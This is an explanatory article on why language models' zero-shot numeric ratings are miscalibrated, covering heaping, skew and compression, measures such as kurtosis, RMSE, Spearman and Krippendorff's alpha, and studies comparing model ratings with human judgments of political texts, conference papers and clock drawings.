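# Why zero-shot ratings by language models are miscalibrated: preferred numbers, prompt wording and overconfidence

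## How a language model gives a rating, and how a set of ratings is checked

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and researchers now use these models to rate, for example, how negative a campaign ad is, how fluent a translation is, or how toxic a comment is. In the simplest method, zero-shot pointwise rating, the researcher shows the model one text, describes a numbered scale without giving worked examples, and records the number the model returns. These ratings often put texts in a sensible order, but their values are less reliable. They cluster on a few numbers, are distributed over the scale differently from human ratings, and differ from one model to the next. Researchers have proposed three causes: token bias (a preference for certain numbers whatever the text), the wording of the prompt, and overconfidence (too much probability on a single number).

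In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) gave several models transcripts of television ads from the 2008 US Senate elections, one ad at a time, and asked them to rate each ad from 1 (positive about the candidates mentioned) to 9 (negative). Meta's Llama-3.3-70B answered 1 or 8 for most of the ads. Nothing in the prompt favored those two numbers. It labeled 1 and 9 and gave some rules of thumb (attacks on a candidate's character generally count as more negative than attacks on the candidate's record), but it didn't describe the numbers in between. The ads may really fall into two groups, praise and attack. To find out, researchers have to compare the ratings with human judgments of the same ads, and the result depends on how the model produced its numbers, which human judgments they use, and how they measure the difference.

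### From a prompt to a number

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary: a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, a digit. Given a prompt, the model computes a real number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

$$P(y) = \frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of token $y$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user chooses. Suppose only the tokens "7", "8" and "9" have logits large enough to matter, and their logits are 2, 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The probability of "8" rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at a temperature of 2, but the order of the three probabilities is the same at any temperature.

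For the purpose of rating, a scale is a small set of tokens, such as the digits 1 to 9, and the researcher disregards the rest of the vocabulary. One way to get a single rating is to take the most likely number, the modal response. In the example that is 8 at every temperature. It would also be 8 for a text where "8" barely beats "7" and for a text where "8" has 99 percent of the probability, so this rule alone can turn a range of weak leanings into a block of identical ratings. (Averaging the scale values by their probabilities gives a probability-weighted score, 7.8 in the example, which keeps some of the lost detail if the model has spread its probability at all.)

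The other common way is to draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* to rate machine translations from 0 to 9. They drew ten answers for each translation at a temperature of 0.7, discarded any that were not numbers, moved out-of-range numbers to the nearest end of the scale and averaged the results. Unlike the modal response, this average can fall between whole numbers.

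Many rating scales stop at 9. Licht and colleagues chose 1 to 9 because some models split two-digit numbers into two tokens. A table in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists "10" as one token in Llama 3, two in Gemma and Qwen, and three in Mistral and Phi, which put a separate space token in front. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that PaLM, early Llama versions and Qwen use one token per digit, whereas newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model that splits "10" begins its highest rating with the token "1", which is also its lowest rating. A researcher who reads only the probabilities of that first token therefore cannot tell a 1 from a 10.

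### Two meanings of calibration

Licht and colleagues describe both the models' scores and their confidence as poorly calibrated, but "calibrated" has a different meaning in each case. Ratings are calibrated when their values and spread match a reference distribution, here that of human-derived scores for the same texts, whereas confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that about 80 percent of the answers to which a model gives a probability of 0.8 are correct.

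A model's confidence can be well calibrated even when its ratings don't match the reference. For example, if "8" is the most likely token for each of a hundred ads, with a probability of 0.4, and 8 is the right rating for forty of them, then the model's confidence matches its accuracy. But taking the most likely number each time still gives a hundred 8s, sixty of them wrong. This mismatch with the reference is the problem for someone using the ratings, and badly calibrated confidence matters to them only as one possible cause of it.

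### The shapes of a bad distribution

Miscalibrated ratings can have several shapes. A skewed distribution has a longer tail on one side; it is right-skewed if most ratings are low and a thin tail extends towards the high ones. A bimodal distribution has two peaks. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) distinguishes two further distortions in model ratings: heaping, in which a few values receive most of the ratings, and compression, in which the model avoids the ends of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 9, a model that uses 4, 5 and 6 about equally often has compressed its ratings towards the middle, while one that uses only 1, 5 and 9 has heaped them without compressing them. A good rater should produce two peaks if half the collection is praise and half is attack, but two isolated spikes with almost nothing between them are more suspicious.

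Survey statisticians studied heaping long before anyone asked a language model for a score. People who report a count from memory tend to round it to a multiple of 5 or 10. Crawford, Weiss and Suchard (2015), in *Sex, lies and self-reported counts*, treat such a report as the product of two steps. A person has a true count $x$, which comes from a distribution $f$, and then reports a number $y$, which comes from a second distribution $g$ that depends on $x$. In their model a true count of 49 drifts towards 50 more strongly than towards 45. The chance of seeing a given report combines both steps:

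$$P(y) = \sum_x g(y \mid x)\, f(x)$$

The same difficulty arises with a model's ratings. A tall bar at 8 could come from $f$, because many of the ads deserve an 8, or from $g$, because something in the reporting turned 6s, 7s and 9s into 8s. Roberts and Brewer (2001), in *Measures and tests of heaping in discrete quantitative distributions*, define heaping as a preference for some numbers "simply because of the features of this set", so their definition includes a cause. Because a histogram cannot establish a cause, it is safer to use "heaping" for the concentration itself and "token bias" for one explanation of it.

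### Measuring heaping

The easiest measure is the share of all ratings that falls on the one or two most common values. If ratings were spread evenly across nine values, any two would hold 22 percent of them, so a share of 80 percent is clearly high. A high share is a fault only if the reference ratings are less concentrated, and the measure doesn't take those into account. If human raters also put 80 percent of the texts at those two values, the model has done well.

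Sato and colleagues use kurtosis instead. They prefer it to the variance because, in their view, it reflects concentration around particular values, while the variance reflects only how narrow the whole distribution is. Kurtosis is calculated by taking each rating's distance from the mean in standard deviations, raising it to the fourth power, averaging the results and subtracting 3, so that a normal distribution has a kurtosis of zero. A distribution with one sharp peak and a few ratings far from it has a very high kurtosis. For English–German translations, the ratings from the assistant version of Google's Gemma 7B had a kurtosis of 128, compared with 1.5 for the human scores.

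Kurtosis is a misleading measure of how concentrated ratings are when they have two peaks. If half the ratings are 1 and half are 8, every rating lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean, all the fourth powers equal 1, and the kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value. Even use of the numbers 1 to 9 gives −1.23, so ratings confined to two numbers appear less concentrated than ratings spread evenly over nine. The result also depends heavily on the balance between the two numbers. With 90 percent of ratings at 8 and 10 percent at 1, the kurtosis is 5.1.

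A similar problem appears in the results of Sato and colleagues. For Romanian–English translations, the kurtosis of Llama 3 8B's scores fell from 0.56 in the base model to −1.45 in the assistant version, and for Estonian–English it fell from 0.98 to −1.09. Sato and colleagues describe the assistant models' scores on both language pairs as heavily concentrated on specific values, but a reader who saw only the kurtosis would conclude that the heaping had shrunk.

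Tests for heaping in survey research compare how often each value occurs with how often its neighbors do. Roberts and Brewer, who knew of no earlier general measure of heaping, proposed simple measures and tests for comparing samples and methods of data collection. In *Statistical Examination of Rounding Tendencies in the Consumer Expenditure Interview Survey*, a later study from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Wilson and Abdirizak (2017) counted how often households reported each dollar amount, then separately subtracted the counts for the amounts one dollar below and one dollar above. They flagged an amount as heaped if both differences exceeded the average drop by at least two standard deviations. They noted that the method is limited because some goods actually cost 50 dollars, so a spike at 50 mixes rounded answers with exact ones.

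Their test suits data with hundreds of possible values and works poorly on a nine-point scale. Among any nine numbers, at most one can lie two standard deviations above their mean, so the test would miss two equally large heaps, for instance at 1 and 8. The values 1 and 9 have only one neighbor each, and if a model favors both 7 and 8, each heap hides the other. *Quality of reported ages* describes Whipple's index, an older measure that demographers apply to reported ages, which is even less useful here. It compares the number of people who report an age ending in 0 or 5 with the number expected if ages were evenly spread. On a scale from 1 to 9, it would check only the number 5.

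A distance between distributions compares the model's ratings with the reference scores. For two lists of equal length, one such measure, the earth mover's distance, is the average absolute difference between paired entries after each list is sorted from lowest to highest. Skew, compression and heaping all raise this distance, so the total does not show which of them is present. Sorting also discards the link between a rating and its text. A rater who gave 9 to every text that deserved 1, and 1 to every text that deserved 9, could match the reference distribution perfectly. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) calls for any summary figure to be accompanied by a description of whether the errors run in one direction and where on the scale they concentrate.

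### What the ratings are compared with

All of this requires a trustworthy reference, and the kinds in use have different weaknesses. Averages of several people's ratings take fractional values and tend to stay away from the ends of the scale, since a text averages the top score only if every rater gives it that score. Compared with these averages, a model's whole-number ratings will look lumpy even if the model doesn't favor particular numbers. Expert ratings come from people who know the subject, but usually from only a few of them, and experts can favor particular numbers too.

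Comparisons in pairs avoid numbers altogether. A person reads two ads and says which is more negative, then does the same with another two. From many such choices the Bradley-Terry model estimates a position $\lambda$ for each text on a continuous scale. It assumes that the probability of text $i$ winning against text $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\lambda_i}}{e^{\lambda_i} + e^{\lambda_j}}, \qquad \log\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j$$

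The second form shows that only differences between positions matter. Two texts at the same position each win half the time. A text one unit ahead of another wins 73 percent of comparisons against it, and a text two units ahead wins 88 percent. The estimation procedure searches for the positions that make the observed choices most probable. If a text wins all its comparisons, its best-fitting position is infinitely high, so statisticians add a penalty that pulls extreme positions toward the others.

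Adding 10 to every position in a Bradley-Terry model changes none of the probabilities, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, for example by making the positions sum to zero. To compare the positions with ratings from 1 to 9, the analyst also rescales them, often so that the lowest text gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The mildest ad in a collection would then get 0 even if every ad were a vicious attack. A Bradley-Terry reference can therefore show that a language model has put texts in the wrong order or distorted the relative gaps between them, but it is weak evidence that the language model's ratings are too high overall.

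Human reference scores also differ from one another. Licht and colleagues report that experts' direct ratings of the campaign ads had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Bradley-Terry scores from other people's comparisons of the same ads. For survey answers about fear of immigration, the correlation was 0.77. A model whose ratings of the ads correlate at 0.85 with either set of human scores is therefore about as close to that set as the other set is.

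Some applications build the scale from the models' own answers, without a human reference. *Rating the Raters* (2026) examined this situation with Rasch measurement, which jointly estimates each comment's position on the scale, each question's difficulty and each rater's severity. Two questions ranked differently on the scale built from language models' answers than on the human scale. The question about hate speech had a lower difficulty, and the question about dehumanization had a higher one. Models that share a distortion will agree on it, so their agreement isn't evidence that their ratings are undistorted.

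### Order, distance and the uses of a rating

Most studies that compare ratings with a reference report rank agreement, distance error or both. They usually measure rank agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the ratings and the ranks of the reference scores. Tied texts get the average of the ranks they share. The usual measure of distance error is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between rating and reference.

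Rank agreement can stay high even when ratings heap on a few numbers. Suppose a rater scores a large collection of texts that has no ties in the reference ranking, and uses only two numbers, the lower one for the bottom half and the higher one for the top half. The rater's Spearman correlation with the reference is 0.87, which many studies would consider a good result.

A small example shows how the two figures can diverge. Five texts have reference scores of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and three imaginary raters score them on the same scale.

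| Rater | Ratings | Mean | Spearman | RMSE | Texts at 7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5.0 | – | – | 2 |
| A | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1 |
| B | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7.0 | 1.00 | 2.45 | 3 |
| C | 1, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 6.6 | 0.71 | 2.68 | 4 |

Raters A and B both put the texts in the right order, so either is good enough for sorting. Rater C identifies the mildest text but leaves the other four tied. B and C have similar RMSEs, but B's errors can be corrected by doubling each rating and subtracting 9, which reproduces the reference exactly. No formula applied to C's ratings can separate the four tied texts.

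B also shows that the RMSE depends on how the scores are rescaled beforehand. B's error disappears if a researcher stretches each rater's scores and the reference scores so that the lowest in each set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, but it remains if the researcher maps the printed ends of the scale, 1 and 9, to 0 and 1. A Bradley-Terry reference requires some rescaling, so RMSE figures from two studies are comparable only if both studies rescaled in the same way.

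A's mean matches the reference mean, but only because its errors at the low and high ends cancel. On the top two texts alone, A's mean would be 7, while the reference mean is 8. B's mean is two points too high and C's is 1.6 points too high, so either would give a misleading picture of how negative the ads were on average.

The gaps between ratings matter when a study measures how much more negative one group of texts is than another. B halves every gap, so it would show a difference between two parties' ads in the right direction but at half its size. A keeps the outer gaps at their true size and halves the inner ones. C widens the two-point gap between the first two texts to seven points and reduces all the others to zero. Licht and colleagues likewise advise that heavily heaped ratings are tolerable if a study needs only the order of texts, but that researchers who need the distances between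 texts should consider the RMSE when choosing a model.

Cut-offs are the most fragile use of ratings because the result depends on what a single number means. If texts rated 7 or higher count as attacks, there are two attacks in the reference, one in A's ratings, three in B's and four in C's, so even the rater with perfect order and a small distance error gets the count wrong. The number's meaning may also shift with the design of the scale, a possibility that *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tests by changing only the scale in the prompt. A different cut-off can reverse the verdict on a rater. With a cut-off of 3 or higher, the reference has four texts, and C, the worst of the three raters on both summary figures, picks out exactly those four, while B counts all five.

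## Political texts rated by five models and compared with human judgments

The Senate ads are one of three collections of political texts on which Licht and colleagues compared models' ratings with human judgments. Earlier researchers had paid people to compare the texts in pairs, and Licht and colleagues used those comparisons to compute Bradley-Terry reference scores for all three collections.

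### The texts, the scales and the models

*A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding* (Carlson and Montgomery, 2017) presents a method for measuring political concepts by having online workers compare texts two at a time. Two of the collections come from that work. One is the 935 ads, and the other is 334 answers to an open survey question about immigration, which workers compared by how much fear, anxiety or worry the writer expressed. The third collection, which Park compiled in 2021, contains 3,499 short statements that members of the US House of Representatives made in committee hearings between 1997 and 2017. Workers chose the statement in each pair with more grandstanding, meaning that the speaker took positions or praised and attacked people instead of describing facts or asking for them.

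The workers made 6,489 comparisons of survey answers, 9,489 of ads and 38,348 of statements. On average, each survey answer was compared with about 38 others, and each ad or statement with 20 to 22.

Licht and colleagues based their rating prompts on the original instructions to the workers. They instruct the model to rate only fear, from 1 (none) to 9 (extreme), and to disregard dislike or resentment of immigrants. The grandstanding scale runs from 1 (factual) to 9 (opinionated), with procedural remarks, which are neither, in the middle. The five models are Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, 32B and 72B, where B stands for billions of parameters. All are assistant models from 2024 with downloadable weights.

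### What the ratings looked like

The reference scores for fear of immigration have two peaks and are symmetric around the middle of the scale. None of the models' ratings had that shape. Licht and colleagues describe the Qwen ratings, especially those of the 7B model, as right-skewed, meaning that most survey answers got low fear ratings. The ratings from both Llama models had two peaks but were not symmetric, and both models gave a large share of the answers a 6.

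Praise and attack in the ads could explain the two clusters in Llama-3.3-70B's ratings, but not why the upper cluster is at 8 rather than 9, the negative end of the scale. A cautious human rater might also reserve 9 for something worse, so the cluster at 8 is odd but not clearly wrong.

Licht and colleagues measured rank agreement and distance error on 100 texts from each collection. They used probability-weighted scores, which can somewhat reduce the clustering of ratings at preferred numbers, and expressed the errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

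| Model | Fear: Spearman | Fear: RMSE | Ads: Spearman | Ads: RMSE | Grandstanding: Spearman | Grandstanding: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

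Models often ranked the texts much better or worse than the size of their errors would suggest. Llama-3.3-70B ranked the ads nearly as well as the best model, but its errors were more than twice as large. Llama-3.1-8B had the smallest errors on both fear and grandstanding, but its ranking was the second worst on each.

A rater who answered 5 for every text would have an RMSE of 0.29 if the reference scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a lower one if they clustered near the middle. By that comparison, Qwen-2.5-7B's fear ratings were further from the reference scores than a constant answer would have been, even though they carried information about the order of the texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Licht and colleagues tested only on the ads, had a rank correlation of 0.89 and an RMSE of 0.25, so the pattern isn't confined to models with downloadable weights.

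All five models did worst at ordering the grandstanding statements. Their scores ranked 64 to 66 percent of pairs the same way the workers did, compared with 77 to 81 percent for the ads. The workers may also have found the statements hard to compare, which could explain some of the gap.

### How far the models agreed with one another

Licht and colleagues measured agreement between models with Krippendorff's alpha. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a comparison of 13 language models with human coders, gives the formula in this form:

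$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement within texts}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

The numerator measures how far apart two raters' scores for the same text are, and the denominator measures how far apart randomly paired scores would be. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value.

For numerical ratings, researchers commonly measure disagreement as the squared difference. Suppose one rater gives five texts 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and another gives the same texts 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The squared difference averages 6 between ratings of the same text and 13.3 between randomly paired ratings, so alpha is 0.55, even though both raters put the texts in the same order. Alpha can therefore be low just because raters use the scale differently.

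But a high alpha doesn't rule out heaping. If one rater gives nine texts the scores 1 to 9, and another gives the lowest four a 1 and the other five an 8, alpha is still 0.84.

The agreement between each pair of models was as follows.

| Pair of models | Fear | Ads | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 32B | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 72B | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
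| Qwen 7B and Llama 70B | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 32B and Qwen 72B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 32B and Llama 8B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 32B and Llama 70B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 72B and Llama 8B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 72B and Llama 70B | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Llama 8B and Llama 70B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Licht and colleagues conclude that the models often agree moderately at best. That fits fear and grandstanding, where the ten pairs of models average 0.48, but it understates agreement on the ads, where they average 0.71. Dropping one model would not have solved the problem, because the outlier was Qwen 7B on fear, Llama 8B on the ads and Llama 70B on grandstanding. Models from the same developer did not always agree more closely, since Llama 70B was closer to Qwen 72B than to Llama 8B on all three collections.

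*The signal is the ceiling* cites work by Yang and colleagues (2025) that also found low agreement, with alphas between 0.16 and 0.69 for pairs of models across fourteen published studies.

Licht and colleagues argue that the models' conflicting rating distributions cannot all be true, and that this undermines the reliability of the ratings. The argument doesn't depend on the human reference, because the models rated the same texts with the same prompt. It assumes that a 6 is supposed to mean the same thing whichever model gives it. Someone who treats each model's numbers as a separate scale, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, can accept different values as long as the models rank the texts in the same order. But a researcher who reports that the average survey answer scored 3 out of 9 for fear relies on the shared meaning, and another model might have given a quite different average.

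The choice of model can also change a study's findings. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) re-ran published political science analyses with measures derived from language models. In one, an estimated effect changed sign. In another, the best generative model gave an estimate close to the human benchmark while other generative models overestimated the effect, and there was no way to predict which way a given model would shift the result.

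This risk remains even when a model agrees well with human raters on average. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), which had eight models rescore student essays from an education experiment, points out that such a model can still give low scores to essays from the treatment group in particular, which would make the treatment look less effective than it was.

### The units of a Bradley-Terry score

The comparison with the human reference has a weakness that the comparison between models doesn't share. Bradley-Terry positions are measured in log-odds of winning a comparison. The workers' choices don't determine how many points on a nine-point scale one unit of log-odds equals, or whether that number is the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top. The usual even rescaling preserves the shape of the distribution of positions, but an uneven rescaling changes it without changing the order of the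 texts.

The model already contains one such stretch. Besides the position $\lambda$, the technical appendix by Licht and colleagues defines each text's strength as $e^{\lambda}$, and both quantities give the same winning probabilities. If five texts have positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, mapping the positions linearly onto the scale from 1 to 9 gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which is symmetric. Mapping their strengths the same way gives 1, 1.3, 2.0, 3.8 and 9, which is strongly right-skewed.

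A model that rated these texts 1, 1, 2, 4 and 9 would have an RMSE of 0.26 against the positions and 0.02 against the strengths, on the scale from 0 to 1. Its ratings would look poor in the first comparison and nearly perfect in the second, and the human judgments are not enough to decide which comparison to use.

The symmetry of the fear reference depends partly on the choice of log-odds as the unit, which weakens the findings about exact shape and means that the skew in the Qwen ratings isn't an error in itself. The prompt also defines 1 as no fear at all and excludes mere dislike of immigrants, so a careful reader might well give many survey answers a 1. The workers, by contrast, had to choose the more fearful of two answers even if neither expressed any fear. This is only a partial defense of Qwen 7B's ratings, which also had the worst rank correlation of the five models. The RMSE figures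 have the same weakness as the findings about shape, because they also depend on the spacing of the reference scores.

The objection is weaker against the heaps of identical ratings, because stretching the reference scale can move two texts closer together but cannot make them tie. When Llama-3.3-70B gives most of the ads a 1 or an 8, the user loses any differences within each group, whatever units the reference has. The ads in each heap could still be close enough to share a number, so the heaps are firmer evidence of lost detail than of wrong values. The objection doesn't apply to the conflict between models, because alpha compares their ratings directly and doesn't use Bradley-Terry scores.

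### Checks on the human scores

Licht and colleagues also checked whether the human reference scores were a suitable standard. On the ads, the models' ratings had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 with the experts' direct ratings, slightly above the 0.85 between the experts' ratings and the workers' comparisons. On fear, the models' correlations with the experts were 0.66 to 0.75, below the 0.77 between the experts and the workers. Because these are all rank correlations, they support the order of the reference scores but don't test their spacing.

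For a second check, Licht and colleagues used pairs of survey answers that the model and the reference ranked in opposite order. They drew 60 pairs from those with the most extreme disagreements, restricting the sample to answers of similar length. Four people, including two of the study's authors, then judged which answer in each pair expressed more fear, without knowing which ranking came from the model.

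The majority sided with the model in 41 pairs and with the reference in one. The remaining 18 were ties or had no valid majority. A statistical method that accounts for each annotator's estimated reliability favored the model in 35 pairs and the reference in one, although its published counts add up to only 51 pairs. In one of the printed examples, the reference had ranked an answer that calls immigration "a good thing" as more fearful than one about people arriving without proper papers.

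The result is lopsided enough to show that the reference misplaces some texts, but it probably overstates how many. The sample contains only extreme disagreements, where a badly misplaced text is most likely to appear. Some survey answers also recur in different pairs among the printed examples, so a few misplaced answers could account for many of the 41 wins. The four annotators often disagreed with each other as well (alpha = 0.41).

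The winning scores came from Qwen-2.5-72B with five worked examples in the prompt and probability weighting. Because these were not zero-shot ratings, the check doesn't show that the skewed ratings from Qwen 7B or the clustered ratings from Llama 70B are accurate. Still, it means that a model with imperfect rank agreement may make fewer mistakes than its correlation suggests.

### Possible causes and newer models

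Licht and colleagues attribute the miscalibrated ratings to token bias and prompt wording, but they rely on other researchers' experiments for both causes. Their own comparison uses a single 1-to-9 scale and one rating prompt per collection of texts. To measure either effect, a researcher would have to rate the same texts with different numbers or different wording.

The results count against the simplest version of each explanation. Five models given identical prompts produced conflicting distributions, so the wording alone doesn't determine the ratings. Llama-3.3-70B favored 6 for the survey answers but 1 and 8 for the ads, which a fixed preference for one number would not produce. Its high confidence in its most likely answer helps explain why averaging barely smooths the heaps in its ratings, but not why the upper heap for the ads is at 8 rather than 7. Rounding the models' weights to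 4 bits is an unlikely cause. When Licht and colleagues reran two of the models at full precision, with examples in the prompt, no rank correlation changed by more than 0.015.

The five models are now about two years old, but Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with somewhat newer ones. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, they had 22 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, score 23,228 arguments from a British television debate program on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right). People then compared 934 pairs drawn from 100 of the arguments. The best model's ranking agreed with the human ranking at an alpha of 0.86. To select those 100 arguments, Robinson and colleagues had sorted arguments into bands by their average score from 12 models, and the bands from 0 to 10 and from 90 to 100 were empty.

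Averaging across models pulls scores away from the ends of the scale even if individual models use them, and a mainstream debate program may air few extreme arguments. The 100 arguments were also deliberately spread across the remaining bands, which makes them easier to rank than a random sample. The study therefore supports the finding that models can order political texts well, but it is weaker evidence that any single model avoids the ends of the scale.

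Reports from October 2026 describe heaping in other settings. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) found that ratings of written exchanges on a scale from 0 to 10 pile up at 5 to 7 unless the prompt discourages this. These ratings form a single heap near the middle, unlike the two far-apart heaps that Llama-3.3-70B produced for the ads. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* tests models from 2026, including a successor to the Qwen models, on rating political leaning and other qualities, but it varies the scale itself.

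## Ratings of papers, patients, employees and survey answers compared with human ratings

The political texts gave only weak evidence on whether the models' ratings were too high or too low, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed units. In other fields, people have rated the same material as the models on the same numbered scale, so the ratings can be compared directly. In these comparisons, some models avoided the ends of the scale, some gave ratings that were too high or too low on average, and one mostly used two numbers that were far apart.

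### Conference papers

Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, had five models review 1,000 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025. DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B are general-purpose models. The fifth, OpenReviewer, is a small Llama model further trained on real peer reviews. Each model reviewed every paper with a long prompt and again with a more concise one. The table gives the published percentage of ratings at each level under the long prompt, and the means and standard deviations calculated from those percentages.

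| Rating | Human reviewers | DeepSeek | Gemma | GPT-5 | OpenReviewer | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3–5 | 48 | 9 | 11 | 42 | 44 | 17 |
| 6 | 28 | 6 | 37 | 32 | 30 | 18 |
| 7 | 11 | 12 | 33 | 15 | 12 | 19 |
| 8 | 10 | 59 | 19 | 9 | 12 | 44 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 5.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

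DeepSeek and Qwen gave few ratings in the middle of the scale and more 7s and 8s than the human reviewers did. Żurawicki and colleagues describe this pattern as common to all five models, but the other three don't fit it well. Gemma rarely gave a 3 or a 5 but gave more 6s than the human reviewers, and GPT-5 and OpenReviewer stayed close to the human distribution across the whole scale.

Almost three quarters of DeepSeek's ratings were an 8 or a 2, though human reviewers gave a 2 to only 1 percent of papers. As a result, its ratings varied more than the human ones. They also had little relation to the reviewers' opinions of each paper. The human reviewers agreed only modestly, with an average alpha of 0.34 for ICLR and 0.24 for NeurIPS. When Żurawicki and colleagues added DeepSeek to the panel as an extra reviewer, alpha fell to 0.14 and 0.12.

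The two peaks appeared only with the long prompt. With the concise prompt, DeepSeek gave 93 percent of the papers an 8, and Qwen gave 52 percent an 8 and 36 percent a 9. Only GPT-5's ratings agreed meaningfully between the two prompts, with an alpha of 0.76 for ICLR and 0.47 for NeurIPS. The models also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Under the long prompt, DeepSeek chose 4 in 99 percent of its reviews, while human reviewers chose 4 in 46 percent of theirs and often chose a lower number.

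Some of the gaps and bumps may come from the conferences rather than the models. ICLR changed the set of available ratings over the years, and NeurIPS moved to a scale from 1 to 6 in 2025, but the published distributions pool all the years. Gemma gave 9 percent of papers a 4 and fewer than 2 percent a 5. Most of those 4s could have come from NeurIPS 2025, which supplied one paper in ten and where a 4 was in the upper half of the scale, so Gemma may not be skipping 5. The new scale could also account for some of DeepSeek's 2s, but not all, because they make up almost 15 percent of its ratings, more than NeurIPS 2025's share of the papers.

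### Clock drawings

In a common screening test for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a trained rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 of these drawings one at a time, using a prompt that described all six scores. The sample contained about 100 drawings for each human score, so a good rater would have used all six scores about equally often.

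GPT-5 came within one point of the human score for 92 percent of the drawings. A vision model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on scored drawings was that close for 91 percent. But GPT-5 did poorly at the ends of the scale, where it gave the correct score to 35 percent of the 0s and 22 percent of the 5s. Most of its errors there were one point toward the middle. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 with a human score of 5. Gemini gave a 5 to only three of those 100. GPT-5 showed the same pattern on a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

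Some errors toward the middle of the scale are unavoidable, because any error on a drawing scored 0 is too high and any error on a drawing scored 5 is too low. The specialized model, a useful baseline for this effect, erred toward the middle on 26 percent of the drawings, compared with 34 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore made more of these errors than the task alone would explain, though not far more.

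GPT-5 gave a 5, the top score, to 26 drawings that humans scored 4 and to 22 that humans scored 5, so its top score didn't separate the two groups. Zhang and colleagues argue from the 26 that GPT-5 can recognize an excellent drawing and is merely reluctant to give the top score, but these counts are evidence against that. Their argument works better at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that humans scored 0 and to only two of those that humans scored 1. It could evidently tell some of the worst drawings from those one point better, but it used the lowest score too rarely.

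Zhang and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether the prompt was the cause. In the first, they added 30 example drawings, five for each score. In the second, they removed the medical language, in case it made the model cautious about extreme judgments, and told the model it was an expert in image quality.

| Prompt for GPT-5 | Average error (points) | 0s scored correctly | 5s scored correctly |
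|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical language | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The share of 5s that GPT-5 scored correctly ranged from 5 to 52 percent across three prompts, so the prompt clearly matters a great deal at the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models avoid extreme scores intrinsically and not because of the prompt. That is plausible for the lowest score, where neither change to the prompt made much difference.

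Zhang and colleagues count a score of 3 or lower as a sign of impairment. GPT-5's most typical errors, scoring a 0 as a 1 or a 5 as a 4, therefore don't change the screening decision. Screening is affected when GPT-5 gives a good drawing a 3 or lower.

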